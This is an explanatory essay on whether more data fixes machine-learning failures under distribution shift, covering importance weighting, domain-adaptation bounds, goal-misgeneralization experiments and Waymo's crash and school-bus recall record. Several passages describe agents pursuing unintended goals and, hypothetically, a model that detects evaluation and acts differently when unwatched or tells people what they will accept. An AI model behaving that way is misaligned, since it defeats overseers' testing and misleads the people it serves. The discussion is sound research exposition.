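# Will more data fix machine learning's failures in unfamiliar situations, or do some lie beyond any data people can supply?

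## What does it mean for a model to fail outside its training data?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. An engineer who wants a program to recognise stop signs gathers photographs, attaches the correct answer to each, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs agree with those answers. The finished function is the model. Each photograph with its answer is a training example, and the answer is its label. When the right output is an action, a recording of a person doing the task correctly, called a demonstration, can replace the label. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alphabet's self-driving unit Waymo, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million examples. Each example pairs five seconds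 of traffic with the eleven seconds that followed.

Every collection of training examples reflects where and when people gathered it. The training distribution, P, is the range and frequency of situations that supplied the examples. The distribution in use, Q, is the range and frequency of situations in which people use the model. Engineers usually test a model on a random part of the data held back from training, so the result predicts performance in use only as far as Q resembles P. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. An input that is absent from P, or very rare in it, is out-of-distribution (OOD).

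### Error as an average

A model's error rate is an average over situations, and frequencies set the weights in that average. Let p(x) be the share of situations of kind x in training, q(x) their share in use, and e(x) how often the model errs on them. Then:

- error under P = the sum, over every kind x, of p(x) · e(x)
- error under Q = the sum, over every kind x, of q(x) · e(x)

Take a driving model and only two kinds of situation.

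| | Ordinary streets | Closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training, p(x) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share in use, q(x) | 95% | 5% |
| Error rate, e(x) | 0.1% | 30% |

On the training distribution P, the average error is 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 30%, or about 0.13%, which is one error in roughly 770 situations. Suppose the company then sends the same model to a city that is digging up its roads, where closed lanes make up 5% of driving. The average becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 1.6%, which is one error in 63. The model has not changed, and it was just as bad at closed lanes before, but they caused less than a quarter of its errors under P and cause 94% of them under Q. These are round figures for illustration, but the weak spot is real. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over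 Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In this example, the right way to drive past a closed lane is the same in both places, and only the mix of situations differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a covariate being an input variable. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks, whose everyday name varies across the United States, so the same translation can be right in one region and wrong in another. Similarly, drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States but generally not in New York City.

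Concept shift is the harder of the two to notice. If every cat were renamed "dog" overnight, photographs of cats would look the same, so unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. The old labels would also be wrong for the new situation, so adding more of them would do harm. For an extreme change like this, Dive into Deep Learning recommends collecting new labels and training again from scratch. However, the line between covariate and concept shift depends partly on what the inputs record. If the inputs include the name of the city, the New York rule about red lights is the right answer for New York inputs, and a model that lacks the rule does so because its training data is missing examples.

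### Reweighting, and where it stops working

Covariate shift has a standard correction, importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to work by Shimodaira in 2000. The engineer multiplies each training example's contribution to the average by q(x)/p(x). For closed lanes that weight is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and for ordinary streets it is 0.95/0.999, about 0.95. The correction works because p(x) cancels:

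p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x) = q(x) · e(x)

The weighted average over the old data therefore equals the error under Q, so the engineer can calculate the 1.6% figure before any car reaches the new city. The engineer can also train the model on the weighted average. A mistake on a closed lane then counts fifty times as much as before, and the training procedure adjusts the model accordingly.

In practice, nobody knows the ratio and it has to be estimated. Dive into Deep Learning describes one way to do this, which is to mix equal numbers of inputs from training and from the new setting, then fit a simple classifier to predict where each came from. The classifier's odds that an input came from the new setting serve as that input's weight. This method requires recordings from the new city but no labels for them.

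Weighting adds no information, though. A set of 10,000 training examples contains about ten closed lanes, and weighting makes those ten stand in for 500, so one unusual case or wrong label among them counts fifty times. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise, in which an exponent on the ratio sets how much of the shift to correct. With an exponent of one half, the weight of 50 drops to about 7, which leaves part of the shift uncorrected but makes the result depend less on a few examples. The best exponent depends on things the engineer does not know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are.

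Reweighting can lose its effect in large neural networks, the kind of model behind most current systems. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights affected these networks early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the training examples perfectly. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading to the usual loss functions, the formulas that score a model's mistakes. The penalty in these functions shrinks exponentially as the model's confidence in a right answer grows. Loss functions whose penalty shrinks more slowly restored the effect. Reweighting can therefore still work in large networks, but an engineer who adds weights and changes nothing else may gain very little.

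All of this requires p(x) to be above zero. If the company had never recorded a closed lane, the ratio q(x)/p(x) would be infinite, and there would be no example to apply it to. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that no other method of learning from the same data can guarantee a solution. Suppose two worlds are identical on every ordinary street, but the correct response to a row of cones is to follow them into the oncoming lane in one world and to stop in the other. Both worlds yield the same training data, so a method that uses only this data produces the same model in both, and in at least one of them that model is wrong at half the cones or more. The proof assumes that the right response to the cones is unrelated to the right responses elsewhere. On real roads they are often related, since a row of cones blocks a lane much as a parked lorry does.

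A model's output doesn't show when an input lies outside its training data. In an experiment from *Exactness at Inference* (2026), small neural networks learned the curve y = x² from points between −3 and 3. Networks of this type approximate a curve with straight pieces. Training on more points from this interval cut the error there almost tenfold, because the pieces were better placed. Outside the interval, the network extends the last piece, and it computes wrong values by the same operation that gives good values inside. A straight line that continues the curve's slope at x = 3 reaches 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36.

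### Rare cases, absent cases and what fills the gap

Driving has a long tail of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched Waymo's logs of 6,391,012 miles for difficult scenes, such as those with construction zones, debris or cyclists. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers discarded some 70% of that, which left 0.03%. A situation can also belong to the training distribution and still be missing from the data in hand. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, compares this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which will almost certainly include no grand prize even though grand prizes exist. He adds that many tail cases contain nothing new except the combination. A pedestrian, a pole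 and a stop sign, for example, are all familiar. If the pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop and then go on when the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

What a model does where examples are thin or missing depends on its inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Some such bias is unavoidable because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, several models can fit the data perfectly and disagree about everything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They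 then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on each planet, and its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) fixed two other faults in that set-up and then varied how much of the past the network could use. Given a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, but given only the last few positions, it worked out forces, as Newton had. This design choice, with no new kind of data, determined whether the network learned ellipses, which describe little besides orbits, or forces, which carry over to other problems.

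A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. Baniodeh and colleagues use this one for driving:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a graded measure of error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of training examples. The researchers estimate the remaining constants from experiments. E is a floor that stays however large N and D become, and β determines how quickly the last term shrinks as D grows. Halving that term takes four times the data if β is 0.5 and sixteen times if β is 0.25. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits a similar curve with a floor to models that generate driving video. In Waymo's experiments, the loss fell along a curve of this type as computation grew, with some flattening towards the end. The team could not tell whether the curve flattened because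 the loss was nearing the floor or because their data set was limited.

Such a law describes average error on situations like those in training, and it need not hold anywhere else. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, checked this with more than 700 tests. In a typical test, they removed every material containing a certain chemical element, trained a model on the rest, and had it predict the energy of the removed materials. Most of the tests were easy. One network scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on 85% of the single-element tests in one database, because most of the removed materials closely resembled others still in the training data. Most hydrogen compounds, however, lay outside the region that the training data covered, and the error on them rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 materials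 to a million. None of the added materials contained hydrogen, and training on more of them strengthened a bias that was wrong for hydrogen.

The hydrogen failure is an extreme case from one field, and it had an obvious remedy, since the researchers had removed the hydrogen compounds on purpose and could have put them back. People can likewise record closed lanes. For other failures, people may be unable to supply the data, either because no one knows the right answer or because the situation can't be staged before it happens.

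## Which missing data could people supply, and which could they never supply?

These two obstacles, an answer nobody knows and a situation nobody can record or stage in time, make four cases, because missing data can face either one, both, or neither.

| | A person can label it | No person can label it |
|---|---|---|
| People can obtain the situation beforehand | A closed lane | A plan too complex to judge |
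| People cannot obtain it, or only by luck | An aircraft on a road | A first irreversible action taken without supervision |

People can easily supply the missing data on closed lanes, given time and money. Cars pass closed lanes every day, and any competent driver can show what to do there.

Hardly anyone will ever record an aircraft on a road, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, recalls a Tesla that ran into a parked jet. Labeling such a case is easy, since anyone who sees a jet across the lane knows that the car should stop, but thinking of it beforehand is hard. Waymo acknowledges in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that nobody can find every such case on the road, so it simulates rare events before its cars meet them. With simulation, people can supply the missing data, provided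 that a person or a program thinks of the aircraft and the simulated scene is realistic enough for the training to carry over to real roads.

People can collect many examples of plans that are too complex for them to judge, but they can't label them. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People could build the accelerator to see whether it works, but that is slow and expensive, and it only tests for the consequences they notice. They could also reject every design they can't follow, but they would lose any good ones.

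The last cell combines both problems. Suppose a model that has always worked under supervision can, for the first time, take an irreversible action with nobody watching. People cannot stage this faithfully, because somebody is watching the staged version and the model may detect the test. Nobody has seen how an action of this kind turns out either, and once they have, the label comes too late. Some irreversible actions fall outside this cell because people can judge them in advance. For example, a person can say beforehand that a model should not wipe a hospital's only backup, so only the situation is missing.

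### When retraining can replace foresight

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a program, or agent, to chop trees on a grid. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a score, called the reward. The agent learned continuously in a world that could not be reset, where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down almost every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers changed the world so that a fully cleared forest never regrew, the agent still cleared it, and no later experience could help.

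Most mistakes are not like that, and a system can learn from them afterwards. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano works out when this is enough. Let T be the number of decisions a system makes, ρ the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that go by before the system can train on a new one. If it keeps retraining on the cases it actually meets, its total shortfall against an ideal system should be at most some constant times

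ρ · k · √T

Going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies this total by ten, so the shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. A distribution shift then causes poor behaviour until retraining corrects it, and nobody needs to foresee the shift. But if one decision can lose everything, ρ equals everything at stake, and the formula doesn't rule out that loss. The result is also proven only for convex loss functions, which have a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

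The argument also assumes that every decision gets a correct score. The fact that each mistake does little harm can therefore make up for situations that people failed to obtain, but not for answers that they don't have. Christiano points out that a world in which every mistake is small could still go wrong through many small steps, none of which people understand.

### Judging without demonstrating

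Whether a person can label a case is a matter of degree. At one end are tasks that people can do and record. A little further along are tasks that they can judge but not perform. A passenger who has never held a driving licence can't demonstrate a smooth stop but can tell one from a jolt, and that judgement can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Beyond these are cases that people can judge only with help. Waymo has built an AI critic that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, and its engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. The critic saves them time, since an engineer could judge any one clip unaided. For the accelerator design, people would need help understanding the design itself. "Beyond human labelling" always means beyond what people can do with the time and tools they have, so the boundary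 can move. A physicist with six months and a good simulator may be able to check a design that the same physicist couldn't check in an afternoon.

### What unlabelled data can guarantee

A company can often record a new setting long before anyone has labelled the recordings. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved how much such recordings reveal about a model's errors there. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions and a fixed class of rules from which the learning method chooses. For every rule h in the class:

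error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + D + λ

As before, P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. To find D, take any two rules in the class and compare how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q. D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ belongs to the single rule that does best on both distributions together, and it is that rule's error on P plus its error on Q. (With a finite sample of recordings there is one more term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

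The proof is short. Call the best single rule h*.

1. Wherever h is wrong on Q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus their disagreement on Q.
2. By the definition of D, their disagreement on Q is at most their disagreement on P plus D.
3. Wherever they disagree on P, one of them is wrong. So their disagreement on P is at most the error of h on P plus the error of h* on P.

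Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

In the earlier example of closed lanes, the model's error on P was about 0.13%. Two rules that differ only at closed lanes disagree in 0.1% of situations under P and 5% under Q, so D is 4.9%. If some rule gets everything right under both P and Q, λ is zero and the bound on the model's error in the new city is about 5%. The actual error was 1.6%, so the bound is loose, but the company can calculate every part of it except λ without labels from the new city.

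D can only be measured roughly, because calculating it exactly is impractical even for simple rules. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, much as engineers do to estimate importance weights, and treat the settings as close if the classifier does little better than guessing. This estimate can be too low, so it can't support a guarantee.

λ poses a worse problem. Take New York City's different rule about turning right at a red light. Suppose the camera images do not reveal the city, and such turns make up 2% of situations in both places. The images then look the same everywhere, so D is zero. Yet a model that is perfect elsewhere is wrong in 2% of situations in New York, and λ is 2%, because any single rule must be wrong in one place or the other. No quantity of unlabelled images from New York would reveal this. Estimating λ means measuring some rule's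 error on Q, which takes right answers from Q. Ben-David and colleagues add that anyone with enough of those could do without the old data altogether.

In their own experiment, they assumed that λ was negligible. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, then applied them to clothing reviews. The assumption was sensible because people praise books and coats in much the same words, and star ratings were available to check it. As the theory predicts, classifiers made more errors on clothing when their training reviews differed more from clothing reviews.

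Ben-David and colleagues also worked out when the old data stops being useful. With numbers chosen to resemble the review task, about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting are enough that the bound is lowest when training ignores the old data entirely, even if that data is unlimited. For plans too complex for people to judge, they can't supply any labels from the new setting, so they have to assume that λ is small without being able to check.

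A more flexible model doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose the new inputs lie entirely outside the training data. A very flexible class of rules will contain one that is right on both P and Q, which makes λ zero. But it will also contain pairs of rules that agree on every input in P and disagree on every input in Q, which makes D 100% and the guarantee useless.

### Two rules that fit every label

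Such pairs of rules also occur in practice. Which rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias and, as Shah and colleagues add, on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Only an example on which the two rules give different answers can distinguish between them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, its inductive bias favoured colour, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had settled whether the goal was the yellow thing or the line, so this is not clearly a mistake.

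Language models can also learn a different rule from the one their examples were meant to teach. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion adjustable values, ten example dialogues about sums. Each sum contained two letters with unknown values, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns well, but when a sum had none, it still asked a pointless question first, such as what 6 was. All ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer".

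Chance can matter as much as bias. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments on models for images, medical scans, language and health records. Models that did equally well on ordinary held-out data performed differently on stress tests, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random starting values. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences, because it should have made all the models worse together.

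With colours, sums and closed lanes, people can look for an example on which the two rules disagree and label it. Christiano worries about another pair of rules, "give the true answer" and "give the answer that a person would accept", which agree wherever the labellers are right. Separating them requires a case in which the labeller is wrong and somebody else knows better. Researchers can create such cases by using a poorly informed labeller, but not for questions that nobody can answer.

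### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on such a pair of rules uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran capably to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right.

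To find out more exactly what the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something different. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference.

More varied training data largely fixed the failure. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and raising that percentage helped further.

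Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the failure in *CoinRun* without any reward in the new levels. Their program watched 50 levels with displaced coins and worked out two candidate goals that both fitted the original training. It could then show a person one picture of success for each goal and ask which was right, so the person could judge the goal without demonstrating it in the game. The researchers tested each player on 50,000 levels.

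| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| New program, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| New program, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent got the coin in most levels, but mostly because the coin lay in its way. It did less than four percentage points better than a player that ignores the coin. A single human choice between two goals made a large difference, but the program first had to find those goals, and it needed recordings from the new levels to do so.

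In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how many separating examples a model needs, using shares from one in 100,000 to one in ten in three maze games. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough.

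Simple arithmetic shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each level is scored between 0 and 1, and separating levels make up 1% of training. An agent that fails all of them and does perfectly elsewhere loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training rarely reaches the best possible average, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it can produce an agent that always runs to the corner. The same arithmetic applies to roads, although the specific thresholds from these games do not. Difficult scenes made up only 0.03% of the miles in Waymo's logs, so a model could fail in most of them and still have an excellent average. Engineers who want such scenes to count have to deliberately increase their share of the training data.

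Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to do this automatically. A second program keeps choosing levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese falls furthest short where the cheese is not in the corner, so those levels come up more often, and nobody has to know the wrong goal in advance. In the cheese game, this worked with a 1% share of such levels, while ordinary training had needed about 10%.

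The researchers say their method assumes that both requirements from the table are met. People must be able to train the agent in the separating levels, and they must have a reliable reward there. The second requirement caused trouble even in a maze game with keys and chests, where the program estimated the best achievable score poorly and one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. When given exact scores, that version succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried.

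### Is this one problem or two?

People who disagree about whether data will fix these failures often have different cells of the table in mind. Optimists think nearly everything belongs in the top left. Elon Musk has said that Tesla needs about ten billion miles of real driving to make unsupervised driving safe. Tesla's fleet had passed that total by May 2026, though with human drivers supervising, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). *Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment* extends the optimistic view to AI in general, arguing that a model is only as good as its data, so people should build a data set of what they want the model to do. On this view, a cleaning robot trained in Los Angeles will plausibly manage in New York, and new data can fix whatever goes wrong.

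CoinRun supports this where people can recognise the right behaviour, since adding a few varied levels corrected most of the failure. But people can supply data on what they want only if they can recognise it when they see it. The author also conjectures that models far outside their training data behave more or less at random, which would make them fairly harmless. The evidence on this is mixed. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, as the conjecture predicts. When they replaced the guide with one that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though its inputs included those losses, and it scored worse than an agent moving at random would have.

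Marcus doubts that data can close even the gaps that people can label. In a 2016 interview, which he quotes in his 2023 essay, he argued that how well machine learning works depends on how closely the situations it is used in resemble its training data. A person who has seen few parades can still reason that the road is full of people and it would be best to stop and wait. A system that has mostly memorised its examples may not. The world also keeps producing new oddities, such as a driverless car getting stuck in wet concrete the week before he wrote the essay, so Marcus expects that people will never finish listing them.

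Marcus's examples are all things that a person could label at a glance, so he and the optimists disagree about how many oddities there are and how quickly learning about one helps a model handle many others. He conceded in 2023 that snow and rain had become less of a problem than in 2016, and Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles with no one at the wheel. Whether a situation resembles the training data also depends on the model. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, D changes with the class of rules, so a parade can be far from the training data for one model and close to it for another. Marcus wants methods that reason about unfamiliar scenes, which are in effect methods with a better inductive bias. Waymo has moved in that direction, and now uses models trained on both images and language for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash.

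In late 2022, Christiano argued in a post that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Stephen Casper replied in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* that the two overlap a great deal. He argued that people would have to develop techniques for reliability and for detecting unfamiliar situations to make self-driving cars go well, and that they could later adapt these techniques to problems with higher stakes.

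Christiano replied in December 2022 that he agreed with most of this, but that his own research aimed at two dangers. One is a model that predicts what a person would say instead of what is true. The other is a model that detects when it is being evaluated and behaves differently when it appears free to act. He thought the first was very unlikely to be a serious problem for self-driving cars, because people can obtain the true answers to the questions that matter for driving. He added that anyone who wants safer cars should find out which failures matter most and work on those directly.

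Christiano is right about the answers to most questions about driving. If a model predicts that a cyclist will turn left, the recording shows a few seconds later whether the cyclist did. Waymo's training examples pair situations with outcomes in this way, so nobody had to label them by hand. But the recordings don't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, and Waymo notes that the other traffic in a replayed recording doesn't react to the car. The company therefore uses simulations in which other road users do react. A model generates those reactions, which may be wrong, though people can test many of them on a track. True answers are also no help with an aircraft that nobody has thought of. People can therefore label driving cases, as Christiano argues, but they may not be able to obtain all the cases they need.

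Casper doubted that the tools would differ. He replied that any misaligned model does bad things on some set of inputs, and he struggled to think of a tool that would find only such faults. Another participant suggested a test for whether a model honestly reports what it knows. That test would do little for a car that drives badly because it cannot do better. Casper answered that the technique behind the test, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, could also serve other purposes.

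The maze experiments give Casper some support. Researchers developed the method of seeking out an agent's worst levels to make training more efficient and agents more capable, and it also turned out to correct wrong goals. Christiano himself accepted that searching for inputs that make a model fail could plausibly serve both purposes. But such a search needs a person or a reliable score to identify failures. The same goes for alarms that detect unfamiliar situations. When an alarm goes off in a car, the car can stop and a remote operator can look at the road and decide what to do. But if the alarm flags an accelerator design that nobody can follow, the person alerted can still reject the design but is no better able to judge it.

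## Have self-driving failures shrunk as the miles have accumulated?

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether more data will fix machine learning's failures. People can label almost any situation on a road, Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, and a federal order requires the company to report its crashes. If failures disappear with more experience, these cars should be having fewer of them.

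### The crash record

Waymo publishes a running tally of its crashes beside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than estimated for human drivers, and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

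Two earlier updates make the same comparison over shorter distances. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles, and in June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer over 220 million. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% both times.

The company also gives the number of crashes avoided, which is enough to work out the counts behind the percentages. If the cars had F fewer crashes than expected, and this is a reduction of r, then:

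- expected crashes = F / r
- actual crashes = F / r − F

Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo. The March update, which covers 170 million miles, doesn't give the number of crashes avoided. The latest human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 36 over that distance, and a 92% reduction from 36 again leaves about 3 for Waymo.

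| Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | | 71% fewer (34 against 117) | |
| 170 million | 92% fewer (3 against 36) | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | 94% fewer (3 against 50) | 82% fewer (67 against 372) | 82% fewer (155 against 862) |
| 271 million | 95% fewer (3 against 58) | 82% fewer (80 against 437) | 82% fewer (183 against 1,024) |

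The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at about three while the cars drove another 100 million miles, which raised the estimated reduction relative to human drivers from 92% to 95%. Three crashes are too few to show whether the cars improved during those months. If three crashes fell at random over 271 million miles, the chance that all of them would fall in the first 170 million is (170/271)³, or about one in four. A count of three also fits, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a long-run average of anything from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even at 85%, the cars would do far better than human drivers. The latest count may also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

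Airbag crashes are more common, so they are better evidence of change. Waymo's cars had 34 of them in their first 71 million miles and about 46 in the next 200 million, a fall from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The published percentage reduction understates the improvement because it includes the early miles; for the later miles alone, it is about 86%. These crashes became rarer as the miles accumulated, but Waymo also changed its software, vehicles and mix of cities in that time, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

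The reduction in all injury crashes has not changed. Between the last two updates, Waymo's cars had about 28 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 162, a reduction of 83% (or between about 80% and 86%, given rounding in the published figures). This may be partly because other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of the remaining crashes, 88, were front-to-rear collisions, which Waymo has reduced by only 48%, while it has cut injury crashes between vehicles at intersections by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. If many of the 88 happened this way, no amount of training data would prevent those crashes.

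### What the human benchmark leaves out

Waymo takes its benchmark from police records and mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It weights each area by how much its own cars drive there, the same correction importance weighting makes for covariate shift. Some differences remain. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage figures are annual averages. None of its five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

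The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, the true reductions are larger than the published ones.

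The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and those in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

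The mix of cities also affects the overall percentage. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco. But human drivers have more than three times as many per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. If Waymo moved some of its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall reduction would rise even if the cars didn't improve. Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who finds the results more convincing because they are consistent from city to city.

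Tesla's ten billion miles don't extend this series, since human drivers were supervising the cars and could take over before a crash.

Despite these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo also argues that its cars' crash rate is so low that they must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. That argument is reasonable for common hazards that often cause crashes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but weaker for rare mistakes that usually hurt nobody. In Austin, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes and has the lowest injury rate of its five cities, at 0.52 crashes per million miles, yet a school district there has repeatedly recorded its cars driving past stopped school buses.

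### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA judged that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened, because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week.

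The cause was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and made the car drive on.

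A shortage of examples does not explain this failure well. The cars recognised the bus and began to stop for it, and they had not shown the fault before the update. A change meant to improve one part of the software made an existing feature hazardous. Accumulated miles offer limited protection against this kind of failure, because the miles before August were driven on different software.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over clearing its path. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and cars can stay on the road if the remedy is a software update. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving two million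 miles a week, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles, and a short road test would probably not have revealed the fault or confirmed the fix.

The violations continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 and that six occurred in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district complained, in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November, so some of the cars in that letter may still have been running the old software. The old software can't explain the later cases, though. The district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, and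 Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the recall.

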